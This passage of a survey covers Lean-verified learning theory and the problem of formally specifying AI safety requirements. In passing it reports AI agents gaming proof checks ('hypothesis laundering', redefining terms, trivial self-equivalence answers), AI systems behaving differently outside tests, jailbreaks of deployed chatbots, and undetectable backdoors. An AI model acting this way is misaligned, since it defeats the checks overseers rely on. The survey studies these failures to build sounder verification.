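of L*, and that for some classes no learner can do better, up to constants and logarithmic factors. With L* = 0.01, d_N = 10, d_DS = 100 and 100,000 examples, each term is 0.001. The earlier rate, √(d_N/n) + d_DS/n, ignores how small L* is and gives 0.011.

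The Lean development has about 4,500 lines, adds no axioms, and proves the lower bound with explicit constants. For the numbers above, every learner has an excess error of at least 0.00015 on some distribution. The Lean theorem takes as input a set of labelings with DS dimension d_DS and Natarajan dimension at most 1. An earlier paper proved that such sets exist. Lean has checked a cycle of six labelings like the one above, so the lower bound is fully proved in Lean for d_DS = 2.

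The upper bound is less complete. The learner works in three stages, and Lean takes the guarantees for these stages, which also come from earlier work, as hypotheses. It then proves that the learner's error is at most

L* + 12√(L*Γ) + 20Γ + a₁ + a₂

where Γ measures the complexity of the third stage relative to the sample size, and a₁ and a₂ are the errors that the first two stages allow. The calculation that turns this into the displayed rate exists only on paper, as does an extension to predictors that return several labels. A footnote to the abstract describes the main theorems as machine-checked and refers to an appendix that sets out these limits. That description fits the lower bound much better than the upper one.

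The appendix also records where the formal and written proofs differ. The written proof calculates the conditional distribution of the hidden labeling given the sample, while the Lean proof uses only a counting argument. For example, if the sample shows that the first label is 1, two of the six labelings remain, (1,1) and (1,2), and any guess for the second label is wrong for at least one of them. The Lean proof also uses a simpler measure of how hard two distributions are to tell apart, which avoids logarithms. The Lean version of the theorem is stronger because no classifier, even one outside the class, has an error below L*.

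### Recovering hidden variables

LeJEPA is a method for training a network on pairs of related views, such as two nearby video frames. It pulls the network's outputs for the two views together while keeping the outputs close to a standard normal distribution, because otherwise the network could return the same output for every input. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) assumes that N independent standard normal variables z produce the first view, and that the variables behind the second view have correlation ρ with them. Its first theorem is that if the outputs are exactly standard normal, the average squared distance between the two outputs is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, with equality only if the network's output is a rotation or reflection of z.

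The proof splits each output into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, … of its variance. The correlation between the two views is then

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

For ρ = 0.9, a linear output has correlation 0.9 and contributes 0.2 to the loss, while a purely quadratic one has correlation 0.81 and contributes 0.38. Lean has checked that the sum is at most ρ, and equal to ρ only if w₁ = 1. The proof takes Mehler's formula, which gives the sum, as an axiom. Two more axioms state that an output with w₁ = 1 is linear, and that linear outputs with a normal distribution form a rotation or reflection. Most of the analysis is therefore in the axioms, and Lean has checked only a short inequality and the steps that combine it with them.

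The paper's inventory names 13 axioms in total:

- Four are for this theorem.
- Two are for the converse, that only normally distributed variables allow such recovery.
- Three are for a second proof of the first theorem: the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, Jensen's inequality and the Mazur–Ulam theorem.
- Two are for a version with approximate assumptions.
- Two are for a theorem about planning, and state that expected costs carry over from the true variables to the rotated ones. Lean then only has to use the costs' symmetry under rotation and add up the steps.

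Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the verification is "modulo standard background lemmas". That description is fair for Jensen's inequality but generous for the planning axioms, which are specific to the theorem they support. The exact wording of an axiom also matters, because omitting a condition can make it false. The inequality of means, for instance, fails without the condition that the numbers are nonnegative, since the average of −1 and −1 is −1 but the square root of their product is 1. The theorems are about the best possible output, so they do not establish that training finds it.

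### Axioms and hypotheses

Lean's command for printing a theorem's axioms would list the extra assumptions in the LeJEPA proofs. For the multiclass upper bound, it lists only Lean's three standard axioms, because the unproved results are hypotheses in the theorem's statement. A reader who checked only these lists could wrongly conclude that the multiclass bound is unconditional.

Hypotheses are still safer than axioms. A false axiom, such as those in Certigrad's first draft, can make every statement in a development provable, whereas an impossible hypothesis affects only the theorems that assume it, and readers can find it in the statements of those theorems. Rute (2025) remarked on the Lean forum that every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

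### A bound that holds for nothing

A theorem with impossible hypotheses can look reasonable. Let f(w) be the expected loss of a model with one weight w, which can be any real number, and let λ be a positive number. Suppose that

- the slope of f always lies between −G and G, and
- whenever w increases by t, the slope increases by at least λt.

Then after training on a single example, the model's error on new data is 0.

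This has a valid proof. When w increases from 0 to (2G + 1)/λ, the slope must increase by at least 2G + 1 under the second hypothesis, but by at most 2G under the first. The hypotheses contradict each other, so any conclusion follows from them, including an error of 0. Lean would accept the proof without any sorry or added axiom.

Both conditions are common in theorems about training, and neither causes a problem on its own. They can hold together if the weight is bounded. For example, on the interval from −1 to 1, the slope of w² stays between −2 and 2 and increases by 2t when w increases by t. The proof fails under this restriction because the step to (2G + 1)/λ leaves the interval.

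In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), the first author read seven AI-written formalizations that the system had counted as successes and found that three were unfaithful. One had a `sorry` inside its central definition, another proved only one direction of an equivalence, and the third made the event and the probability measure trivial.

### Comparing a proof with its challenge

Lean's comparator tool guards against a proof of the wrong statement. A reader writes the intended theorem in a challenge file, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and someone else supplies a solution file. The tool builds both files in a sandbox. According to the *Comparator* documentation, it checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that every definition used in the statement is the same in both files, so an AI system cannot pass by redefining "error" as 0. It then replays the proof in Lean's kernel and, optionally,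 in a second kernel called nanoda.

The comparator doesn't check the challenge file itself, so the proof of zero error would pass if a reader had written the two contradictory hypotheses there. A challenge can also leave a definition for the solver to fill in, which is easy to exploit. A solver asked to state whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false could answer "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore requires an additional check of such answers, possibly by a person.

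Another safeguard is to have two people or systems formalize the same sentence independently and then prove in Lean that each version implies the other. If no proof is found, either the versions differ or the proof search was too weak. This check cannot reveal a mistake that both versions share.

A related test checks whether two different answers can both be proved correct. For example, if the problem is to find the positive number whose square is 4, and the formal version omits "positive", an AI prover can prove both 2 and −2 correct. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used this method on competition problems and flagged 5.4 percent of the formal statements. Across all its runs, two judges agreed that 187 of 225 flagged statements were unfaithful. The method can miss many errors because it needs proofs of two different answers.

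### Tracing assumptions to a textbook

An AI agent that cannot prove a step may add it to the theorem as an assumption. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*, call this hypothesis laundering, or definition drift if the assumption goes into a definition. Their system divides the work among a manager and seven kinds of specialist agent. One of these, the auditor, puts each assumption of a main theorem into one of four groups:

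- The textbook states it, and the auditor records the quotation and page.
- The textbook implies it.
- Lean needs it to express the mathematics.
- It has no source. The agents then try to remove it, and a person must approve it if they cannot.

An extra assumption can be legitimate. One definition in the library requires the integral of a squared error term to shrink quickly. Mathlib assigns undefined integrals the value 0, so a model with an infinite error could meet this requirement by accident. Wei and colleagues therefore added the condition that the error term is square-integrable, which the textbook takes for granted.

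In the last of the audit's seven checks, an AI agent judges whether all the main assumptions can hold together. This is the right check for the zero-error theorem, but a concrete example verified in Lean is stronger evidence than an agent's judgment. The six labelings in the multiclass paper are such an example, because they show that the lower bound's input exists when d_DS = 2.

FormalSLT relies on its automatic build and axiom checks instead. Its workshop paper, *From Agents to Axioms*, describes a run of almost 62 hours in May 2026 in which AI agents proposed 67 sets of changes and the project merged 60. The resulting library had 412 theorems and lemmas in about 20,000 lines. These checks reliably exclude missing proofs and added axioms, but a vacuous or weakened theorem would pass them all. The FormalSLT documentation helps by stating the limits of some results. It says, for example,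 that one theorem, about adaptive data, bounds risk during monitoring but not during future deployment.

### How often formal statements are wrong

The most detailed measurement is in *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight AI systems on translating 227 statements from university textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra into Lean, without proofs. Two language models graded every output that compiled, and an output passed only if both gave it at least 9 out of 10.

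The best system, an agent that could search the library and read Lean's error messages, produced 198 outputs that compiled. The two models rejected 67 of these. A majority of three blinded reviewers judged 54 of the 67 unfaithful, so at least 27 percent of the compiling statements had the wrong meaning. Lean's error messages helped the agent produce more outputs that compiled, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the check for meaning.

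Newer models seem much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 together had 54 rejected outputs, and a further review classified only 4 as translation errors. This evidence is weaker because AI systems, including Claude Opus 5.5 itself, carried out the review. It also leaves out any errors in the accepted outputs.

Other audits differ on how common errors are. *M2F* (2026) reports that a human expert checked every textbook statement used in one evaluation of its AI system and found nothing to correct. *MathlibLemma* (2026) found that 25 of the 31 invalid AI-written statements it examined lacked a condition such as measurability or integrability. None of these studies measured an error rate for learning theory, which depends heavily on such conditions.

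People also make mistakes when they formalize theorem statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) contains Lean statements of 50 recent research theorems, each written by hand and reviewed. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the formalizations and missing assumptions in 7 of the published theorems.

### Cheap proofs and slow reading

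The same dataset is good evidence that proofs are becoming easy to produce. Browning's team released the statements without proofs on 17 August 2026, on a public benchmark that uses the comparator to check submissions. By 2 October, AI systems had supplied accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 statements. That is remarkable for theorems from a leading journal, though it was not a controlled test, because the submitters chose their own computing budgets and amount of human help.

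The opposing view is that the hard part is now writing the statements. Writing those 50 took ten months, and the team chose mainly the easiest of 207 papers. Many of the others need definitions that Mathlib lacks, and Browning and colleagues warn that AI-written definitions would still need careful review. In a few cases the published wording was incomplete, and the team had to ask the papers' authors what they meant.

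Both views seem right for now, but reading is becoming less work too, since AI audits found mistakes in 11 formalizations that people had already reviewed. These audits can find a missing condition, but when a paper is ambiguous, someone who knows its purpose still has to choose the meaning.

An AI system could probably prove the exact forms of the inequality of means, Jensen's inequality and the Mazur–Ulam theorem that the LeJEPA paper assumes as axioms, because Mathlib already has close versions of all three. This would shorten the paper's list of axioms and test their wording, since an attempt to prove a misstated axiom would fail.

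## What must be formal before AI behavior can be specified

A published theorem is already close to a formal statement, but a requirement on an AI system usually begins as an ordinary sentence, such as "the assistant refuses requests for dangerous instructions". A first attempt to write this as a formula is

Pr[B(x, y)] ≥ 1 − ε, with x drawn from D and y drawn from M(θ, x)

Here x is a user's message and D is the distribution of messages the assistant receives in use. M is the model, θ its weights and y its reply. B(x, y) is true if x is not a dangerous request or y refuses x.

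The formula does not yet capture the sentence. Suppose one message in 10,000 asks for dangerous instructions. An assistant that always complies with these requests fails on only 0.01 percent of all messages, so it satisfies the formula with ε = 0.001. A better version requires the assistant to refuse at least a share 1 − ε of dangerous requests. But an assistant that refuses everything satisfies that version, so a full specification must also require a minimum share of useful replies to harmless messages.

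### The model M

M is the symbol closest to having a formal definition. TorchLean's graphs already define a single pass through a network exactly, over real numbers and over 32-bit arithmetic. But a language model makes many passes, drawing its reply one token at a time from probabilities that the network computes, until it draws an end marker. TorchLean's graphs cannot contain a loop that depends on the data, so a definition of M has to put the loop around the graph. Certigrad's "compose" and the decision stump proof's "bind" already describe one random draw after another. If replies have a maximum length, M(θ, x) is a probability distribution on a finite set.

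Because replies are random, the specification must also state how many replies a user can draw. If the assistant refuses a request with probability 0.99 and a user can draw 100 replies, the chance of at least one dangerous reply is about 63 percent.

A commercial assistant also has hidden instructions, filters and tools, and it often runs in number formats with fewer than 32 bits. Defining all this in Lean would take a lot of work but does not seem to require new mathematics.

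### The inputs D

Mathlib defines probability distributions, so a theorem can include an input distribution D as a variable. Nobody can write down the actual D for an assistant, because it depends on what millions of people will type.

Statistical theorems don't require an explicit input distribution D, because they hold for every D and use only independent samples from it. A company could draw dangerous requests at random from its records and apply a held-out bound like MLCert's. If the assistant refuses all of 299 such requests, the company can state with 95 percent confidence that it refuses at least 99 percent of dangerous requests from the same distribution. A proof that calculates the refusal rate from the weights, without sampling, needs an explicit D.

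### The test B

Messages and replies of limited length form a finite set, so every possible B is measurable, and the problem that complicated VC theory does not arise. The difficulty is choosing the right B. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, so nobody can list the dangerous ones. Nobody has a formula that identifies them either.

One substitute is a trained classifier C. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls such a classifier a specification network and suggests that regulators might provide some as references. Since C is itself a network, the requirement becomes fully formal, but its usefulness depends on how well C's verdicts match people's. Suppose a reply passes C with probability 0.999, and the probability that a reply both passes C and would be rejected by people is at most 0.01. People would then accept at least 98.9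 percent of the replies.

The 0.01 has to come from M's own replies, and it may not stay at that level. Training M to satisfy C can favor replies on which C is wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it.

B also depends only on the text, whereas harm depends on what happens afterwards. The same table of drug doses can help a nurse and injure a patient who misreads it. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish requirements on outputs from requirements on outcomes, and note that requirements on outcomes need a mathematical model of the world. One of their examples is a chatbot that never gives harmful advice. They concede that this would take a very detailed world model, and that people disagree about borderline cases of harm.

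### Statements of different strength

The same B can appear in claims that need very different mathematics.

| Claim | Mathematics needed | Formal proofs | Theory for large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| B holds for every input in a small region | Bounds on the values in a graph | For small networks | Methods exist but do not scale |
| B usually holds for one fixed model | Concentration inequalities | Yes | Complete for independent tests |
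| B usually holds for any model that training returns | VC dimension, Rademacher complexity, PAC-Bayes | For general classes | Bounds are vacuous or loose |
| B usually holds after the inputs change | Distances between distributions | Easy for the basic inequalities | The size of the change is unknown |
| B holds for every input an attacker could choose | Bounds over all inputs | For small networks | No method covers a whole language model |
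| B holds throughout a long interaction | Induction or probability over sequences of states | For simple controllers | Depends on a model of the environment |

Words can't be varied slightly the way pixels can, so a region of similar texts needs a different definition. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) defines one using the lists of numbers that a language model turns tokens into. For each token, the region contains the lists for all its synonyms and every mixture of those lists. For a sentence of 20 words with five synonyms each, the region covers all of the about 3.7 · 10¹⁵ variants at once. Verifiers can't yet track such a region through a whole language model, so Ladner and Althoff construct it separately at each layer. Even a complete proof would cover only rewordings of one sentence.

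The difference between missing formalization and missing theory is clearest in the claim about any model that training returns. Lean already contains general theorems of this kind, but their bounds are vacuous for large networks. More Lean code would not change this, because no theory, even on paper, explains in useful numbers why these networks do well on new data.

### When the inputs change

Every generalization bound from decision stumps to Dudley's integral assumes that future examples come from the same distribution as the training or test examples. Suppose an assistant wrongly answers 0.1 percent of dangerous requests in English and 20 percent of those in a rarer language. If 1 percent of dangerous requests are in the rarer language, the overall failure rate is about 0.3 percent. If the company then launches the assistant in another country and that share rises to 30 percent, the failure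 rate rises to about 6.1 percent, even though the assistant responds to each message as before.

Two simple inequalities limit the damage:

- If no message becomes more than r times as frequent, the failure rate rises at most r-fold. Here r is 30 if the mix within each language stays the same, so the limit is about 9 percent.
- The failure rate cannot rise by more than the total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of messages. This is 0.29 here, so the limit is about 29 percent.

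Both results can be proved in a few lines, and Mathlib has the measure theory they need. The company does not know r or the distance, because each compares past messages with future ones. If a future message could not have occurred before, r is infinite.

Dalrymple and colleagues give reasons to expect such changes. People may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and powerful AI will itself create new situations. An AI system might also recognize features that occur only in tests and behave differently without them. Inputs that never occur in testing have probability 0 under the test distribution, so a bound based on that distribution does not limit what the system does with them.

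When an attacker chooses the message, averages offer little protection. The requirement then has to be proved for every possible message x, with probability only over the replies, so D disappears from the formula. Testing is a poor substitute for such a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. They also cite work showing that someone can plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. The backdoor result suggests that no practical method can determine whether the requirement holds for every possible set of weights, although one might work for weights that engineers trained to be easy to verify.

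### Many steps in a changing world

For an AI system that acts over many steps, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. Suppose someone has proved that the system is safe for n steps in a world model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a model's risk of error at each step is at most ε, given that it has been right so far, the probability that it gets all n steps right is at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90 percent after 100 steps and 37 percent after 1,000. If ε limits the risk at each step only without that condition, the union bound gives 1 − nε, which is 0 after 1,000 steps.

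Vehicle's proof about the car in a crosswind avoids this decline because it uses induction and fixed limits on wind and sensor error. A similar proof for an assistant that writes software and exchanges messages for weeks would need limits on everything it might encounter. Nobody seems to have a list of limits that is both realistic and strong enough for a proof.

### Proofs from a model's mechanism

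Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what a trained network computes internally. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this knowledge to shorten proofs about one fixed model. Their theorems have the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

where t is an input, l is its correct label, and f scores the model's output. If f is 1 when an output meets the requirement and 0 otherwise, this is the formula for the assistant, with b = 1 − ε.

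A proof has two parts. A program C computes a number from the weights, and a written argument Q shows that, for every model of the given architecture, this number is at most the true average score. Q is short, so the length of the proof depends mainly on how many operations C performs. The options for C range from running the model on every input, which gives the exact average, to just returning 0.

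Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. The input distribution D is uniform over all 16.8 million inputs. In these networks, each number gets about 3.44 times as much attention as the next lower whole number, and the network copies whatever gets the most attention. The 12 gets more than 99.9 percent of the attention in the input 5, 5, 5, 12 but only 53 percent in 11, 11, 11, 12, so it is harder to prove that the network is correct on inputs like the second.

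| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Checking combinations takes about 4 million times fewer operations than running every input, and proves an accuracy only 5 percentage points lower. This is strong evidence that understanding a network can shorten a proof. The proven accuracy is lower because parts of the weights look like noise, and the proof has to assume they combine in the worst possible way. Ten unexplained terms of size 0.1 with random signs typically add up to a total of size 0.3 or so, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to proofs about larger models.

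*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a verifier that receives the weights and an explanation of them. If the verifier is sound, a wrong explanation can weaken the bound but cannot make it false. Similarly, a faulty certificate cannot make TorchLean's checker accept a false claim.

People had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to derive them from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the values in all layers of a model using one list of features. The error bound grows from layer to layer:

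error after a layer ≤ K · (error before it) + new error

where K limits how much the layer can magnify a difference. If K = 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after 12 layers is about 41. In experiments with small language models that write stories, the bounds were informative for single layers of one type but vacuous for a whole model.

Researchers often interpret a layer of a language model through a simpler network that stands in for it, but the interpretation can change when someone rewords the input. Ladner and Althoff certify an upper limit on the difference between the stand-in and the layer. For one layer of GPT-2, special training lowered this limit by about 90 percent. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest when the input was reworded.

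*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) replaces proof with an estimate calculated from the network's weights. Such estimates might give the probability of a failure too rare to appear in any test. So far, the method has good guarantees only for untrained networks, whose weights are random.

Lean could probably check Q for the small transformers with moderate effort. For a whole language model, there is no useful proof on paper yet to formalize. Researchers also lack a shared formal definition of "mechanistic description", according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026).

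In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the speaker describes an automated method that extracts a learned algorithm from a network as Python code. His group then proved in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, that the code adds all numbers correctly. If the code replaces the network, there is no need to reason about the weights. But the proof relies on an exact definition of addition, and "dangerous instructions" has no such definition.

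### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use "guaranteed safe AI" for any approach that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure.

Their best argument is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that other people can examine them. The model can allow a person to behave in any of a set of ways, as the Vehicle proof allows any wind within its limits, so it doesn't have to predict everything. A specification can also be easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Engineers can define a collision, for example, even though nobody can define exactly which images show a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as an example of what theory can achieve.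 About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade.

They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because such a model might exist only in the system's weights, where people could not read or check it.

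ARIA, a British government research agency, funds a program based on these ideas. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so the agency dropped its plan to develop specialized ones. ARIA now wants broader tools for verifying software and hardware, and his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

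The program's revised thesis of May 2026, by Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, also scales back a political aim. The original plan was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers", and Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely. One kind of specification in the thesis limits the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. For the assistant, this could be

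Pr[harm if it replies] − Pr[harm if it does not] ≤ ε

This version would permit facts the user could easily find elsewhere, but calculating either probability requires a model of the user. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

### The case against

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the specification and the world model are the main obstacles. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars rover, whose engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. By one analysis, even perfect software would remove only about 20 percent of the risk in Mars missions.

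Dickson's chatbot example is a requirement never to help spread misinformation. A user might post a reply online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so the developer doesn't know whose minds to model. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. He adds that a user who receives a proof about an online chatbot cannot confirm that the proof is about the system answering them.

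In another talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker argues that safety proofs about DNA would require biology far beyond current knowledge. He welcomes verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

Supporters of formal methods recognized the difficulty early. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia and colleagues listed environment modeling and formal specification among five main challenges. Seshia later co-wrote the guaranteed-safe-AI paper, so he evidently thinks these challenges are worth working on.

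A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that he criticizes a more ambitious plan than the one Dalrymple and colleagues propose. Their examples include a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens, a guarantee that requires a list of pathogens but no simulation of the human body. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the paper, makes a similar point in the LessWrong discussion of the essay. He wants engineers to design systems they can verify, and he focuses on protecting infrastructure. Another participant replies that a program's harmless-looking requests could trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might affect.

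### What the evidence supports

The two sides agree that a verifier can only compare a system with a written specification, but they disagree about how much safety narrow specifications can provide.

The best evidence for narrow specifications comes from computer security. Ammann cites a DARPA program in which verified components, such as the seL4 operating system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. These proofs protect a system from its surroundings, so they are weaker evidence about protecting the surroundings from an AI system. Dickson knows of no formal guarantee of that kind of protection for any system in physical use.

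ARIA's initial focus on cybersecurity fits the critics' view, since security properties are easier to specify than harm. ARIA gives other reasons for this choice, including urgent need and faster feedback.

Progress in AI has not settled the dispute either. AI systems now prove difficult theorems, but Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs. His doubts were about modeling and specification, where there is much less evidence of progress. A compact proof for a whole language model would be a major advance, but it would not resolve those doubts, because someone would still have to supply f.

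An operator could specify some useful properties of an assistant without defining danger, such as that no reply reaches a user until a filter approves it, or that the assistant cannot send an email without a person's confirmation. These are claims about ordinary software, so engineers can prove them without examining θ. Whether the filter recognizes dangerous instructions still depends on B.
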